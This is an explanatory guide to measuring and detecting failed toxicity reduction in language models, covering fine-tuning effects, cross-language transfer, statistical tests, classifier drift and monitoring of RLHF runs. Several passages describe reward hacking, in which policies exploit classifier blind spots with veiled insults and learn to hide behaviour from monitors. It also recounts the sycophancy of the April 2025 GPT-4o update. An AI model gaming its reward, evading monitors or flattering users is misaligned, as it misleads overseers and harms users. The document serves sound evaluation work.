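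The same thing can happen to a commercial model. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, a copy of GPT-4o-mini fine-tuned on Dolly threatened to kill the user for voting in an election. The researchers saw nothing like this from the original. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) also used Dolly, but measured how much models helped with harmful requests on a scale from 0 to 1. Fine-tuning raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score substantially, to 0.300. When the researchers deleted weights involved in harmful responses before fine-tuning, the model scored only 0.036. Harmless fine-tuning apparently brings back less of the harmful behavior when those weights have been removed.

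The models in these experiments had been through general safety training. Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) provide a closer parallel to a detoxification run in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*. They used DPO to detoxify two models, then fine-tuned them on 1,000 non-toxic examples. Most of the improvement survived in both models. GPT-2 Medium's average toxicity score fell from 0.513 to 0.224 after DPO and rose only to 0.237 after fine-tuning. Gemma-2B's score fell from 0.486 to 0.244, then rose to 0.304. That last figure could be a copying error, because the paper reports exactly the same score for Gemma-2B after fine-tuning on ten toxic examples.

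The researchers designed their own method, REPO, to last longer. It trains the model until a small classifier can no longer distinguish toxic from non-toxic continuations using the model's internal numbers, while another term in the training objective keeps the model's predictions on harmless text close to the original's. After the same fine-tuning on non-toxic text, both models' toxicity scores rose by only 0.001.

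Fine-tuning data that contains no abuse can also revive toxic features if they help the model predict the new text. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a pattern of internal activity called the "toxic persona". When researchers artificially strengthened this pattern, the model became better at predicting incorrect advice and worse at predicting almost all of the correct advice. Training on incorrect advice therefore rewards the model for strengthening the pattern. Training on good advice mostly does the opposite, so this is unlikely to be why fine-tuning on Dolly made models more toxic.

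### Transfer to new prompts and languages

Training that reduces toxicity on some prompts can also reduce it on others, because the model uses the same weights for both. Lee and colleagues trained GPT-2 on continuations of Wikipedia sentences, yet its toxicity score more than halved on prompts selected for being extremely toxic. More surprisingly, reducing toxicity in one language can reduce it in others.

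In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) used the same English training pairs to detoxify several multilingual models with DPO. They tested the models in 17 languages, including Arabic, Chinese and Russian, on about 1,000 prompts. Many of the prompts were professional translations from RealToxicityPrompts, and others were written to reflect a particular culture. With 25 outputs per prompt, the probability of toxicity for the 1.3-billion-parameter mGPT fell from 46.8% to 3.9% on average across the languages.

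Four larger models, with seven to eight billion parameters, started between 49% and 64% and ended between 14% and 23%. Li and colleagues think these models improved less than mGPT because training updated less than 2% of their weights, compared with all of mGPT's.

The same neurons that Lee and colleagues studied appear to explain this. In mGPT, a single neuron can have a key that responds to toxic prompts in several languages and a toxic value vector that promotes insults in several languages. When English training makes the neuron less active, it does so for the other languages too.

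Transfer was weakest for Hindi, Korean and Czech. Li and colleagues found that transfer depended on how similar a model's internal representation of a language was to its representation of English. They measured this by how well the model could match sentences with their translations. A developer could run that test before training to see which languages are likely to need their own training examples.

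The training made the text less natural, raising mGPT's perplexity from 18.7 to 23.7, and made the larger models' outputs more repetitive. The toxicity scores came from Perspective, so the experiment covers only languages that Perspective supports.

Other kinds of safety training do not transfer as well between languages. Li and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which models trained in English to refuse malicious instructions refused them much less reliably in other languages, even in Chinese, for which training text is plentiful. A model that seldom writes insults unasked in Korean may therefore still write one when a user asks for it in Korean.

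## Telling a real rise in toxicity from chance or a changed measure

Chris, one of the learners whose toxicity score rose in the FLAN-T5 course lab, posted an average of 0.027 before training and 0.044 after, which the notebook reported as 64% worse. But the notebook tested only 11 dialogues, with one randomly sampled summary of each, which is too few to tell whether the model had changed.

### What 11 dialogues can show

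The usual check compares the difference between two averages with its standard error, which is roughly how much the difference would vary by chance if somebody repeated the test. For two separate samples of n scores, with standard deviations s₁ and s₂,

standard error = √( s₁²/n + s₂²/n )

Chris's standard deviations were 0.036 before training and 0.060 after, so the rise of 0.017 has a standard error of 0.021 and is only about 0.8 standard errors. Researchers usually call a difference significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors, because chance alone produces one that large in only about 5% of tests. The 95% confidence interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the result, runs from a fall of 0.024 to a rise of 0.058, so training could have lowered toxicity, raised it or left it unchanged.

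Even that interval is probably too narrow. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the standard formula usually understates uncertainty when a test has fewer than a few hundred items. With only 11 scores, mostly close to zero, one text can move the average a lot. Ten texts scoring 0.025 and one scoring 0.235 would give almost exactly Chris's average and standard deviation after training. The whole rise could therefore come from a single text that scored well below the usual cut-off of 0.5.

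Other learners saw toxicity scores fall. In *Week3-Lab3-Detoxification*, the average dropped from 0.042 to 0.018, and learners reported falls of 20% and 10% in the threads *Feedback on Lab 3* and *Practical usefulness of RLHF in lab #3?*. One learner in *Toxicity mean value increased after detoxification* saw the average fall from 0.035 to 0.030 while the standard deviation grew from 0.034 to 0.043. This might mean most summaries became less toxic and a few became more so, but a single summary that scored high by chance would have the same effect.

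Eight of the posted runs, including Fernando's, have enough figures to calculate average toxicity before and after training. Across the eight, toxicity rose by 0.003 on average, with a standard error of 0.005. People whose scores rose had more reason to post, so even this small rise is probably an overestimate.

Before training, the eight average toxicity scores range from 0.018 to 0.042, even though the notebook gives everyone the same starting model and the same 11 dialogues. That gap, which training can't have caused, is larger than Chris's rise.

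The learners had accidentally sampled the same model twice and compared the results, which Kaplan (2026) calls a null test in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. Kaplan ran this test on 40 versions and settings of two models, using questions about self-interest. The two samples differed significantly in two of the 40 cases, about the number expected by chance.

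### Hugging Face's results on 400 prompts

Hugging Face's detoxification tutorial used a larger test, which prompted each model with toxic comments and scored 400 continuations of 30 tokens. The first two columns below come from Hugging Face, and the last applies the formula above to its published standard deviations.

| Model | Average before | Average after | Fall, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
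| GPT-Neo 125M | 0.163 | 0.115 | 2.5 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 0.188 | 0.092 | 5.1 |
| GPT-J 6B | 0.170 | 0.151 | 0.9 |

Chance can't plausibly explain the fall in toxicity for GPT-Neo 2.7B, but it could easily explain the one for GPT-J. That doesn't mean GPT-J's training failed. Kaplan recommends that evaluators who find no significant change report how large a change they could have missed. For GPT-J, the 95% interval runs from a fall of 0.059 to a rise of 0.022, so training might have reduced toxicity by as much as a third or slightly increased it.

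Hugging Face also says it kept its best models. If it chose them by these same test scores, the reported falls in toxicity are probably a little larger than the real ones, because luck tends to contribute to the best of several results.

How many prompts would settle the question for GPT-J? If the two models get separate samples of prompts, the number per model is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (s₁² + s₂²) / δ²

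Here δ is the true change the test should be able to detect. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the change. With GPT-J's standard deviations of 0.303 and 0.280 and a change of 0.0189, n is about 3,700, more than nine times what Hugging Face used. Detecting a change half as large would require an n four times as large.

### Using the same prompts for both models

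The cheapest improvement is to give both models the same prompts and analyse the change on each one. Some prompts draw toxic text from almost any model, and a paired comparison largely cancels out such differences between prompts. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula:

paired standard error = √( SE₁² + SE₂² − 2ρ · SE₁ · SE₂ )

SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two averages, and ρ is the correlation between the two models' scores on the same prompts. The lab uses the same dialogues before and after training, but pairing the scores would not be enough to distinguish Chris's result from chance. Even with a correlation of 0.9, the rise would be only about 1.8 standard errors.

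A correlation that high is unlikely when the tester draws one output per prompt, because each output is partly random. Averaging several outputs reduces the randomness. Miller's formula for the number of prompts allows for this by replacing s₁² + s₂² with

ω² + σ₁²/K + σ₂²/K

K is the number of outputs per prompt. The two σ² terms measure how much each model's outputs vary for a single prompt, and ω² measures how much the true effect of training varies from prompt to prompt.

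To compare the designs, suppose that 40% of the variance in GPT-J's scores came from differences between prompts and 60% from random sampling, and that the prompts' true averages before and after training correlated at 0.8. These numbers are invented for illustration.

| Design | Prompts needed | Outputs per model |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompts, one output each | 3,700 | 3,700 |
| Same prompts, one output each | 2,500 | 2,500 |
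| Same prompts, ten outputs each | 530 | 5,300 |

Drawing ten outputs per prompt cuts the number of prompts needed by almost four-fifths but doubles the amount of text to generate. If the evaluator has extra prompts, using them is therefore a more efficient way to measure an average. Drawing several outputs per prompt makes sense when suitable prompts are scarce, or when the evaluator wants to know which prompts' outputs got worse.

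In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) found that randomness in a model's outputs usually adds more noise to a paired comparison than the choice of questions does. On a set of 164 programming problems, combining pairing with averaging over outputs reduced the smallest difference that counts as significant from about 11 percentage points to between 2 and 4. The reduction may differ for toxicity scores.

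Turning off random sampling would also make the scores more stable, but Miller advises against it because it changes the model's behaviour. A model that always picks its most probable token may never produce an insult that it would write one time in 20 with random sampling, and a toxicity test should catch that insult.

### Related prompts and awkward measures

Several outputs for one prompt are not independent evidence, and neither are translations of one prompt or sentences that differ only in the group they mention. Treating them as independent makes the standard error too small. Miller found that the correct standard error was 1.9 times the one calculated by assuming independence for a maths test with each question in several languages, and three times for a reading test with many questions about each passage.

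Some measures, such as expected maximum toxicity, have no simple formula for the standard error, so evaluators can use the bootstrap instead. They draw prompts at random from the test set, allowing repeats, until they have as many as in the original set. They keep each prompt's outputs from both models together and recalculate the change in the measure. After perhaps 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form a confidence interval. If the prompts come in related groups, evaluators draw whole groups, as Kaplan did with questions that each had six paraphrases. The bootstrap can't make up for a very small test set, because it only reuses outputs already collected.

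### Several training runs

A large test can prove that one trained policy is more toxic than the reference model, but not that the training method makes models more toxic. Another run with a different random seed might turn out differently, particularly in reinforcement learning, where the policy trains on its own randomly sampled outputs.

Kaplan repeated some fine-tuning runs with a second seed. In one case, training on harmful medical advice lowered the share of acceptable answers about self-interest by 12.1 percentage points with the first seed and 12.4 with the second. Those runs used supervised training, so PPO may be less consistent across seeds. In the lab, each learner trained a separate copy of the model, so the eight runs together are better evidence about the method than any single run.

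### False alarms from repeated testing

An average can hide worse results on some prompts, so evaluators have good reason to test groups of prompts separately. But each test adds another chance of a false alarm. If training changes nothing and an evaluator tests 20 independent groups at the 5% level, the chance of at least one significant result is 64%.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 20 groups, each difference then has to exceed about three standard errors, and detecting the same change takes nearly twice as many prompts per group. The rise from 7% to 15% that Hawkins and colleagues found on Llama-2's gender prompts is about 1.8 standard errors if the samples are treated as separate, so it misses the 5% threshold even without a correction. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library for paired and clustered comparisons,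 bootstraps and corrections for multiple tests, all of which are decades-old methods.

Checking the results repeatedly and stopping as soon as they look significant also produces false alarms. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, designed a test that allows such checks. It works like a series of bets against the claim that two models' toxicity scores have the same distribution:

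1. The bettor starts with one unit of money.
2. Both models answer the next batch of prompts, and a classifier scores the outputs.
3. A small neural network, trained only on earlier batches, bets on how the two sets of scores will differ. The bettor's money grows if the bet was right and shrinks if it was wrong.
4. The test reports a change if the total reaches 20 units. Otherwise it continues with another batch.

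If the two distributions are the same, no betting strategy can be expected to make money, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%.

Richter and colleagues tried this on chat models whose safety training they had deliberately undone, using Perspective scores and prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. With up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected almost 80% of changes even for the versions that had changed least. When they compared a model with itself, false alarms stayed below 5%. However, the test detects any change in the scores, including a drop after successful detoxification, so the evaluator still has to check whether toxicity rose or fell.

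### When measures of toxicity disagree

Even a real change in a model's outputs can raise toxicity by one measure and lower it by another. In the invented example below, a tester samples four outputs for each of four prompts.

| Prompt | Scores before training | Scores after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55, 0.55, 0.55, 0.15 | 0.95, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.55, 0.55, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.45, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 |
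| 3 | 0.30, 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.40, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.10, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 |

Most outputs become harmless, but one becomes far more toxic than anything the model wrote before.

| Measure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0.30 | 0.16 | Fall |
| Share of outputs scoring 0.5 or more | 31% | 6% | Fall |
| Probability of toxicity | 0.50 | 0.25 | Fall |
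| Expected maximum toxicity | 0.375 | 0.475 | Rise |
| Average of the worst quarter of outputs | 0.55 | 0.475 | Fall |
| Average of the worst eighth of outputs | 0.55 | 0.70 | Rise |
| Highest score | 0.55 | 0.95 | Rise |

The two worst-case averages conflict, and small changes to the test could also reverse the results in other rows. If the tester randomly kept only two of the four outputs for each prompt, expected maximum toxicity would typically fall from 0.36 to 0.26 instead of rising. If the cut-off for toxic text were 0.4 instead of 0.5, the probability of toxicity would rise from 0.50 to 0.75.

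*ToViLaG* (2023), a study of models that work with images and text, criticises both standard measures on similar grounds. Expected maximum toxicity doesn't show how often a model writes something toxic, and probability of toxicity doesn't show how toxic the output is. An evaluator who tries every measure can usually find one that supports the conclusion they prefer, so it is better to choose the measure, the cut-off and the number of outputs before looking at the results. The best measure depends on the harm: the share of toxic outputs suits a service where the main worry is frequent rudeness, while a worst-case average is better if a single vicious answer could do serious damage.

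Zhang and colleagues reported three measures in their January 2026 paper: the share of toxic outputs, the average score of the 50 most toxic outputs, and the single highest score. They fine-tuned four chat models on each of three detoxification datasets and tested them on about 4,000 prompts from ToxiGen. When they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the DetoxLLM dataset, the share of toxic outputs fell from 38.3% to 28.0% and the average of the worst 50 fell from 0.891 to 0.841, but the highest score rose from 0.956 to 0.974.

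That rise is weak evidence of harm. It depends on one output before training and one after, and it was the only rise among the 12 combinations of model and dataset. The highest score also varies without training. For the original Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, it was 0.944 in one of the paper's tests and 0.960 in another. The average score of the worst 50 outputs is more reliable because no single output determines it.

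The highest score also tends to increase with the number of outputs tested. Gehman and colleagues estimated that GPT-2, given no prompt, would reach a maximum of 0.65 on average in 100 outputs. Within 1,000 outputs, most of the models they tested exceeded 0.9. The highest scores of two models can therefore be compared only if both models wrote the same number of outputs.

### When the classifier changes

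A large and consistent difference can still come from a change in the classifier rather than in the model. Jigsaw retrained Perspective several times without letting users choose a version or telling them about every update. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect by rescoring old text.

Gehman and colleagues had scored the prompts in RealToxicityPrompts by September 2020. When the prompts were rescored in February 2023, the number rated toxic fell by nearly half, from 21,744 to 11,676. Many of the changes look like improvements. For example, the score for "Are you developing an IoT product" fell from 0.78 to 0.02. But about 230 prompts changed from non-toxic to toxic, and those with the largest increases mostly contained swear words or slurs. The same update to the scoring tool could therefore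 make one model seem less toxic and another seem more toxic.

The changes also affected comparisons between models. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the outputs of all 37 models in HELM, a public benchmark that was less than six months old. One of OpenAI's models moved from 35th to 23rd place for its share of toxic outputs, although its text had not changed. Rescoring also lowered the expected maximum toxicity of UDDIA, a detoxification method published months earlier, from 33.2% to 23.6%. A researcher who compared a new method's fresh scores with UDDIA's published ones would have credited the new method with an improvement that came from the update.

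Rescoring only the outputs also skews results, because researchers usually report them separately for toxic and non-toxic prompts, and many take those labels from the original dataset. The newer version scores about half of the "toxic" prompts as non-toxic, and these tend to lead to non-toxic outputs. Pozzobon and colleagues found that models therefore looked less toxic on the "toxic" prompts than they did when the prompts were rescored too.

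Length can also distort the comparison. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit its documentation didn't mention. If training makes a policy write longer answers and the insults move past that point, the score could fall even though the full answers are just as toxic.

### When the model's settings change

The conditions under which the policy generates text can also change the results. In Kaplan's study, an unmodified model's results varied by up to about three percentage points between servers. Kaplan also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a model that can reason before answering, on medical advice that was three-quarters harmful. With reasoning switched off, its share of acceptable answers about self-interest was 30 points lower than that of a copy trained only on good advice. With reasoning switched on, it was about one point lower,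 which was within the margin of error. Testing one model with reasoning and the other without could therefore create an apparent difference or hide a real one.

### Separating the possible causes

Pozzobon and colleagues advise researchers to rescore all outputs whenever they compare methods, and to record the date. For benchmarks that add models over time, they also recommend a control set of fixed texts that the maintainers rescore each time. If those scores move, the classifier has changed. An evaluator can also generate new outputs from the unchanged reference model. If their scores differ from those of its old outputs by more than chance would explain, while the control set's scores stay the same, the way the model generates text has changed. A rise that appears only in the trained policy is much more likely to be real.

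These checks will soon be impossible with Perspective. Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access after February 2026, will close the service at the end of December, and offers no help with moving to another tool. Anyone with an unfinished before-and-after comparison has to score both models' outputs before then, or score both again with another classifier. An open classifier with fixed weights avoids unannounced updates, though the software around it can still change, as may have happened in the course lab.

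Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so researchers will still be able to compare a replacement classifier with Perspective on those texts. But an archive can't include Perspective scores for text that models haven't written yet.

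## How evaluators detect training that has gone the wrong way

A careful before-and-after comparison can show that toxicity rose, but only once the run is over, and it doesn't show why. Evaluators can catch some faults before training starts. Others appear in the training curves, and a few show up only when people read the outputs.

### Before training

The easiest check is to run a few dozen texts of known toxicity through the exact code that will compute the reward, and confirm that less toxic texts receive higher rewards. This would immediately reveal a reversed sign like OpenAI's in 2019, because the most toxic texts would receive the highest rewards.

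The set of test texts needs borderline examples as well as clearly harmless and clearly toxic ones. With the label-order error in the FLAN-T5 course lab, a harmless remark still received a higher reward than a strongly toxic text, so a test with only those two would have missed the error. A merely rude remark would have exposed it, because that remark received a far lower reward than the strongly toxic text.

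Testing the classifier on its own would have missed this error, because the classifier worked and the training loop misread its output. Printing the exact text that reaches the classifier also helps. In the same lab, this would have shown that the code was sending the whole dialogue along with the summary.

A correct reward can still change sign later, when the code subtracts the KL penalty or calculates advantages. To check for this, an evaluator can make one small update on a single prompt, using one neutral output and one strongly toxic one. The neutral output should gain probability relative to the toxic one. The penalty needs a separate test because it is zero until the policy has moved away from the reference model. After a few updates, the penalty should lower the reward of any output that has become more probable than it was under the reference model.

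Even correct training code passes the classifier's errors on to the model, so the evaluator should look for the errors that training is most likely to exploit. One way is to pair veiled insults with neutral sentences on the same subject and count how often the insult earns at least as much reward as the neutral sentence. Pairs of harmless sentences that differ only in a word such as "gay" test for false positives.

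Revel and colleagues developed a broader audit that estimates how much each feature of a text adds to its reward. They had GPT-4 Turbo label a preference dataset for 19 features, including harmlessness, eloquence and sexually explicit content, and used regression to separate the effects. The final reward model scored a harmless text 2.09 higher than a harmful one whose other features were the same, on a scale from −8.5 to 6.2. Eloquence added 0.81, although nobody had intended to reward it. A toxicity audit could use features such as sarcasm, profanity and mentions of particular groups. The labelling is the weak point, because a language model may overlook the same veiled insults as the reward classifier.

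### During training

During training, the evaluator plots the policy's average reward and KL divergence on the training prompts. At regular checkpoints, the policy answers a fixed set of held-out prompts, and both the reward classifier and an independent classifier score the outputs. Separate curves for toxic prompts, harmless prompts, each language and each group mentioned in the prompts can reveal a decline that doesn't show in the average.

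Lambert notes that a very large KL divergence can be a sign of a bug or a broken model. But no limit applies to every run, since Faal and colleagues deliberately aimed for 18 nats. A sudden departure from the pattern of earlier runs is therefore more informative than the size of the divergence.

Evaluators also have to read the outputs. Repeated fragments, blanket refusals and a single stock sentence can get good toxicity scores, but a person would recognise any of them within minutes. Anyone who had read a handful of outputs during OpenAI's 2019 run would have stopped it. A useful sample includes random outputs, those with the highest rewards, and those on which the two classifiers disagree most.

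The team should also write down a stopping rule before training starts, because a rising reward makes it tempting to continue, and checking the scores repeatedly without a fixed rule produces false alarms. The rule might be to stop if the independent score is clearly worse than its best value at two checkpoints in a row, or if any large subgroup becomes clearly more toxic than it was under the reference model. The team would then return to the best earlier checkpoint.

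*EvalStop* (2026) compared several automatic stopping rules for RLHF jobs:

| Stopping rule | Share of stopped jobs that were exploiting the reward | Share of healthy jobs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| A separate evaluation score gets worse | 98.3% | 1.5% |
| Training loss levels off | not given | 24.7% |
| The job reaches a fixed point | 57% | 64.5% |

The rule based on training loss also caught only 38.3% of the jobs that were exploiting their reward, because the loss levels off at a similar point in good and bad runs. The rule based on the evaluation score worked much better, but if the independent classifier misses the same insults as the reward classifier, its score will keep improving and the rule will never stop the run.

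Choosing a checkpoint by its score from an independent classifier makes that score look slightly too good, so the final test needs new prompts. Adding the classifier to the reward would be worse, because the policy would then learn to exploit that classifier's errors too. Researchers have found that policies trained against a monitor can learn to hide what the monitor is meant to detect.

### Using a different classifier for evaluation

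When the same classifier provides both the reward and the test score, testing on held-out prompts can't reveal the classifier's errors. A policy that has learned a kind of insult the classifier misses will also use it on new prompts, and the classifier will miss it there too.

It can be hard to tell whether a study used different classifiers for training and testing. In its detoxification tutorial, Hugging Face names Meta's Dynabench hate speech model as the source of the reward, but describes the test only as "evaluate's toxicity metric", a tool from its Evaluate library. According to Hugging Face's *Measurement Card for Toxicity*, that tool uses the same Dynabench model by default. The same model therefore probably supplied both the reward and the test scores.

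An evaluation script that younesbelkada (2023) posted on GitHub in *evaluate the toxicity of detoxified models* matches the tutorial's test in its dataset, its 400 samples and its limit of 30 new tokens. But it loads DaNLP's *Danish ELECTRA for hate speech (offensive language) detection*, a classifier for Danish text. It also uses a copy of Hugging Face's *Toxicity detection measurement* with "offensive" as the default label, which fits the Danish classifier but not the Dynabench one. The tutorial doesn't name the model behind its published results, so either classifier could have produced them.

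Both possibilities weaken the results. The Dynabench model would repeat its own errors from training. The Danish model would be independent, but it barely reacts to English insults. Hugging Face's documentation happens to show scores from both models for the same two sentences:

| Sentence | Dynabench model | Danish model |
|---|---|---|
| "she went to the library" | 0.0002 | 0.0176 |
| "he is a douchebag" | 0.8564 | 0.0203 |

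If the Danish model produced the published scores, even the large fall in GPT-Neo 2.7B's score is weak evidence about toxicity in English. Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by publishing the classifier's exact name and version with every score.

### Classifiers that share errors

Two different classifiers may still make the same mistakes. Detoxify-unbiased and s-nlp RoBERTa, for example, were both trained on Civil Comments, so they learned from many of the same raters' judgements.

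Suppose two classifiers each miss 30% of toxic texts. If their errors are independent, the second misses 30% of the texts that the first missed. At an error correlation of 0.21, it misses 45% of them, and at 0.6 it misses 72%. These are the percentages that matter after training, because most of the remaining toxic text is likely to be text the reward classifier misses.

The figure of 0.21 comes from Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, who measured the average correlation between the errors of ten language models acting as judges. The usual formula for the value of n correlated judges, with ρ as the average correlation, is

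equivalent number of independent judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) · ρ)

For ten judges with a correlation of 0.21, this gives about 3.5 independent judges, which matches the paper's estimate. Adding more judges hardly helps, since even an unlimited number with the same correlation would be worth fewer than five independent ones. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, one system looked significantly better than another only because the analysis ignored shared errors.

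Choosing the most accurate models as judges may make shared errors more likely. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among models that are individually accurate, and among those with the same developer or base architecture. Using another type of judge doesn't guarantee independent errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all of the confident errors made by a different kind of automatic judge, even with instructions meant to prevent them.

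The audit by Revel and colleagues found similar evidence. GPT-4 Turbo matched the human choice on 86% of the pairs that the reward model got right both before and after its final training, but on far fewer of the pairs that the reward model got wrong both times. Although the two models were trained separately, they may judge helpfulness and harmlessness in a similar way that differs from how people do.

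Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate each judge's accuracy and find the mistakes the judges share. In detoxification, the best examples would be the trained policy's outputs, labeled by people. The evaluator could then pick the classifier that catches the largest share of the toxic outputs the reward classifier missed, even if another classifier is more accurate overall.

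### Finding the prompts that became worse

After training, the evaluator can take each held-out prompt, sample perhaps ten outputs from each of the policy and the reference model, and score them with the independent classifier. Reading the outputs for the prompts whose average toxicity score rose most from the reference model to the policy is the most direct way to find harm that doesn't show in the overall average.

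Some prompts will rank among those with the largest increases by luck. Suppose there are 2,000 prompts, training changed nothing, and the scores for any one prompt have a standard deviation of 0.2. With ten outputs per prompt from each model, the largest apparent increase in a prompt's average score would typically be about 0.3. The evaluator should therefore generate new outputs for the worst prompts and keep only the prompts whose scores are still higher after training.

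The remaining prompts may have something in common, such as mentioning one religion, containing a long argument or asking for an opinion. To guard against mistaking a coincidence for a pattern, the evaluator can write more prompts of that kind and test whether the rise appears there too.

### Which outputs people should rate

Human raters need to see outputs that the classifier scored as harmless as well as those it flagged. If they review only flagged outputs, they can find false alarms but not toxic text that the classifier scored too low to flag.

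In the invented example below, each model writes 10,000 outputs, and the table shows how many of them people would call toxic.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs scoring 0.5 or more | 400 | 100 |
| Toxic outputs among them | 280 | 25 |
| Outputs scoring below 0.5 | 9,600 | 9,900 |
| Toxic outputs among them | 96 | 495 |
| All toxic outputs | 376 | 520 |

Human-judged toxicity rose from 3.8% to 5.2% because the policy learned to write insults that the classifier scores as harmless. Raters who saw only the outputs with high toxicity scores would miss this increase. They would report that toxic outputs had fallen from 280 to 25 and that three-quarters of the remaining alarms were false, and they might recommend a more lenient classifier.

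If raters also checked 400 randomly chosen low-scoring outputs from each model, they would find about four toxic ones before training and 20 after. That is enough to show an increase in the toxicity that the score misses. Showing an increase in total toxicity would take more than 2,000 low-scoring outputs per model, because a fall in the toxicity that the score catches partly offsets the rise.

The evaluator has to weight the results when raters see a larger share of one group of outputs than of another. Suppose the trained policy produces 100 high-scoring outputs, of which 25% are toxic, and 9,900 low-scoring ones, of which 5% are toxic. If raters see all 100 high-scoring outputs but only 400 of the low-scoring ones, they will find 45 toxic outputs among the 500, or 9%. Weighting each group's rate by its share of all outputs (1% of 25% plus 99% of 5%) gives the true rate of 5.2%. Welbl and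 colleagues weighted their human ratings in this way.

Nearly all low-scoring outputs are harmless, so a purely random sample of them wastes much of the raters' time. The evaluator can include more outputs on which the classifiers disagree, or more from prompts whose outputs became worse, as long as the results are weighted to correct for the oversampling. Outputs with very high rewards also deserve extra attention, because training pushes the policy toward them. But some ordinary low-scoring outputs should stay in the sample, in case the policy has learned a kind of insult that nobody thought to look for.

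Raters should see the prompt with each output, but they shouldn't know which model wrote it or what score it received.

### What different patterns suggest

The table below lists common combinations of results, their most likely causes and a further check for each.

| Pattern | Likely cause | Further check |
|---|---|---|
| The reward rises, but the independent score on held-out prompts gets worse | The policy is exploiting the reward classifier | Score the same held-out outputs with the reward classifier |
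| The reward and the independent score improve, but human ratings get worse | The two classifiers share a blind spot | Count the toxic outputs that both classifiers missed |
| The average improves, but some subgroups get worse | Averaging, or prompts unlike those in training | Measure the same subgroups on training prompts |
| The reward rises, but its own classifier reports more toxicity in the same outputs | A fault in the reward code | Pass texts of known toxicity through the code |
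| All the tests improve, but users report more toxic text | The test prompts differ from what users write | Test with users' prompts, including requests for abuse |

The further check matters because the first pattern has other explanations. If the reward classifier also scores the held-out outputs as more toxic, the improvement on training prompts has failed to carry over to new ones, and the policy hasn't exploited errors in the reward classifier. If the reward classifier scores the held-out outputs as less toxic, the two classifiers disagree, and people have to decide which is right. The independent classifier could be wrong, for example if the policy has started to mention minority groups more often and that classifier treats their names as toxic.

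When outputs for a subgroup become more toxic, evaluators can separate the two possible causes by comparing results on the subgroup's training prompts with results on new ones. If toxicity also rose on the training prompts, the algorithm probably traded worse outputs there for gains on other prompts. If it fell on the training prompts and rose only on new ones, distribution shift is more likely. A single run can have several of these problems at once, and fixing a code fault may reveal that the model was also exploiting the classifier.

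### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A well-documented failure at OpenAI, which involved flattery rather than toxicity, shows how a new reward can do harm that a company's evaluations don't catch. On 24 April 2025, the company began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please the user. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

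OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made ChatGPT more sycophantic. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately. One was an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. This was an early assessment, so the ratings may not have been the only cause.

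Before OpenAI released the update, automatic tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but they didn't identify sycophancy as the problem, and no launch test measured it. OpenAI released the update because of the positive results and later called this the wrong decision.

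The user trial was a poor check on the new reward. It measured things like thumbs-up ratings and which answers users preferred, so it was likely to favour the same agreeable answers that the reward encouraged. The expert testers were the only independent check, and they were right to be uneasy. A detoxification run has the same weakness as the user trial when one classifier supplies both the reward and the test score.

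OpenAI noticed the problem within two days of completing the release. It changed the model's standing instructions on the Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on the Monday, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release, even if the only evidence is a tester's judgement and the numerical results look good. It planned an early trial for users who want to give feedback. For a detoxification run, a similar policy would let raters' concerns stop a release despite an excellent toxicity score.

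### How OpenAI traced a strange habit to its reward

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) shows, in a more recent case, how a developer can find the reward responsible for an unwanted habit. The models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often, and use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The change was easy to miss because no evaluation score had fallen and a single mention was harmless.

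OpenAI found the first clue by dividing ChatGPT's responses into subgroups. The optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for only 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". OpenAI then compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, the reward for sounding nerdy tended to be higher for the outputs with those words.

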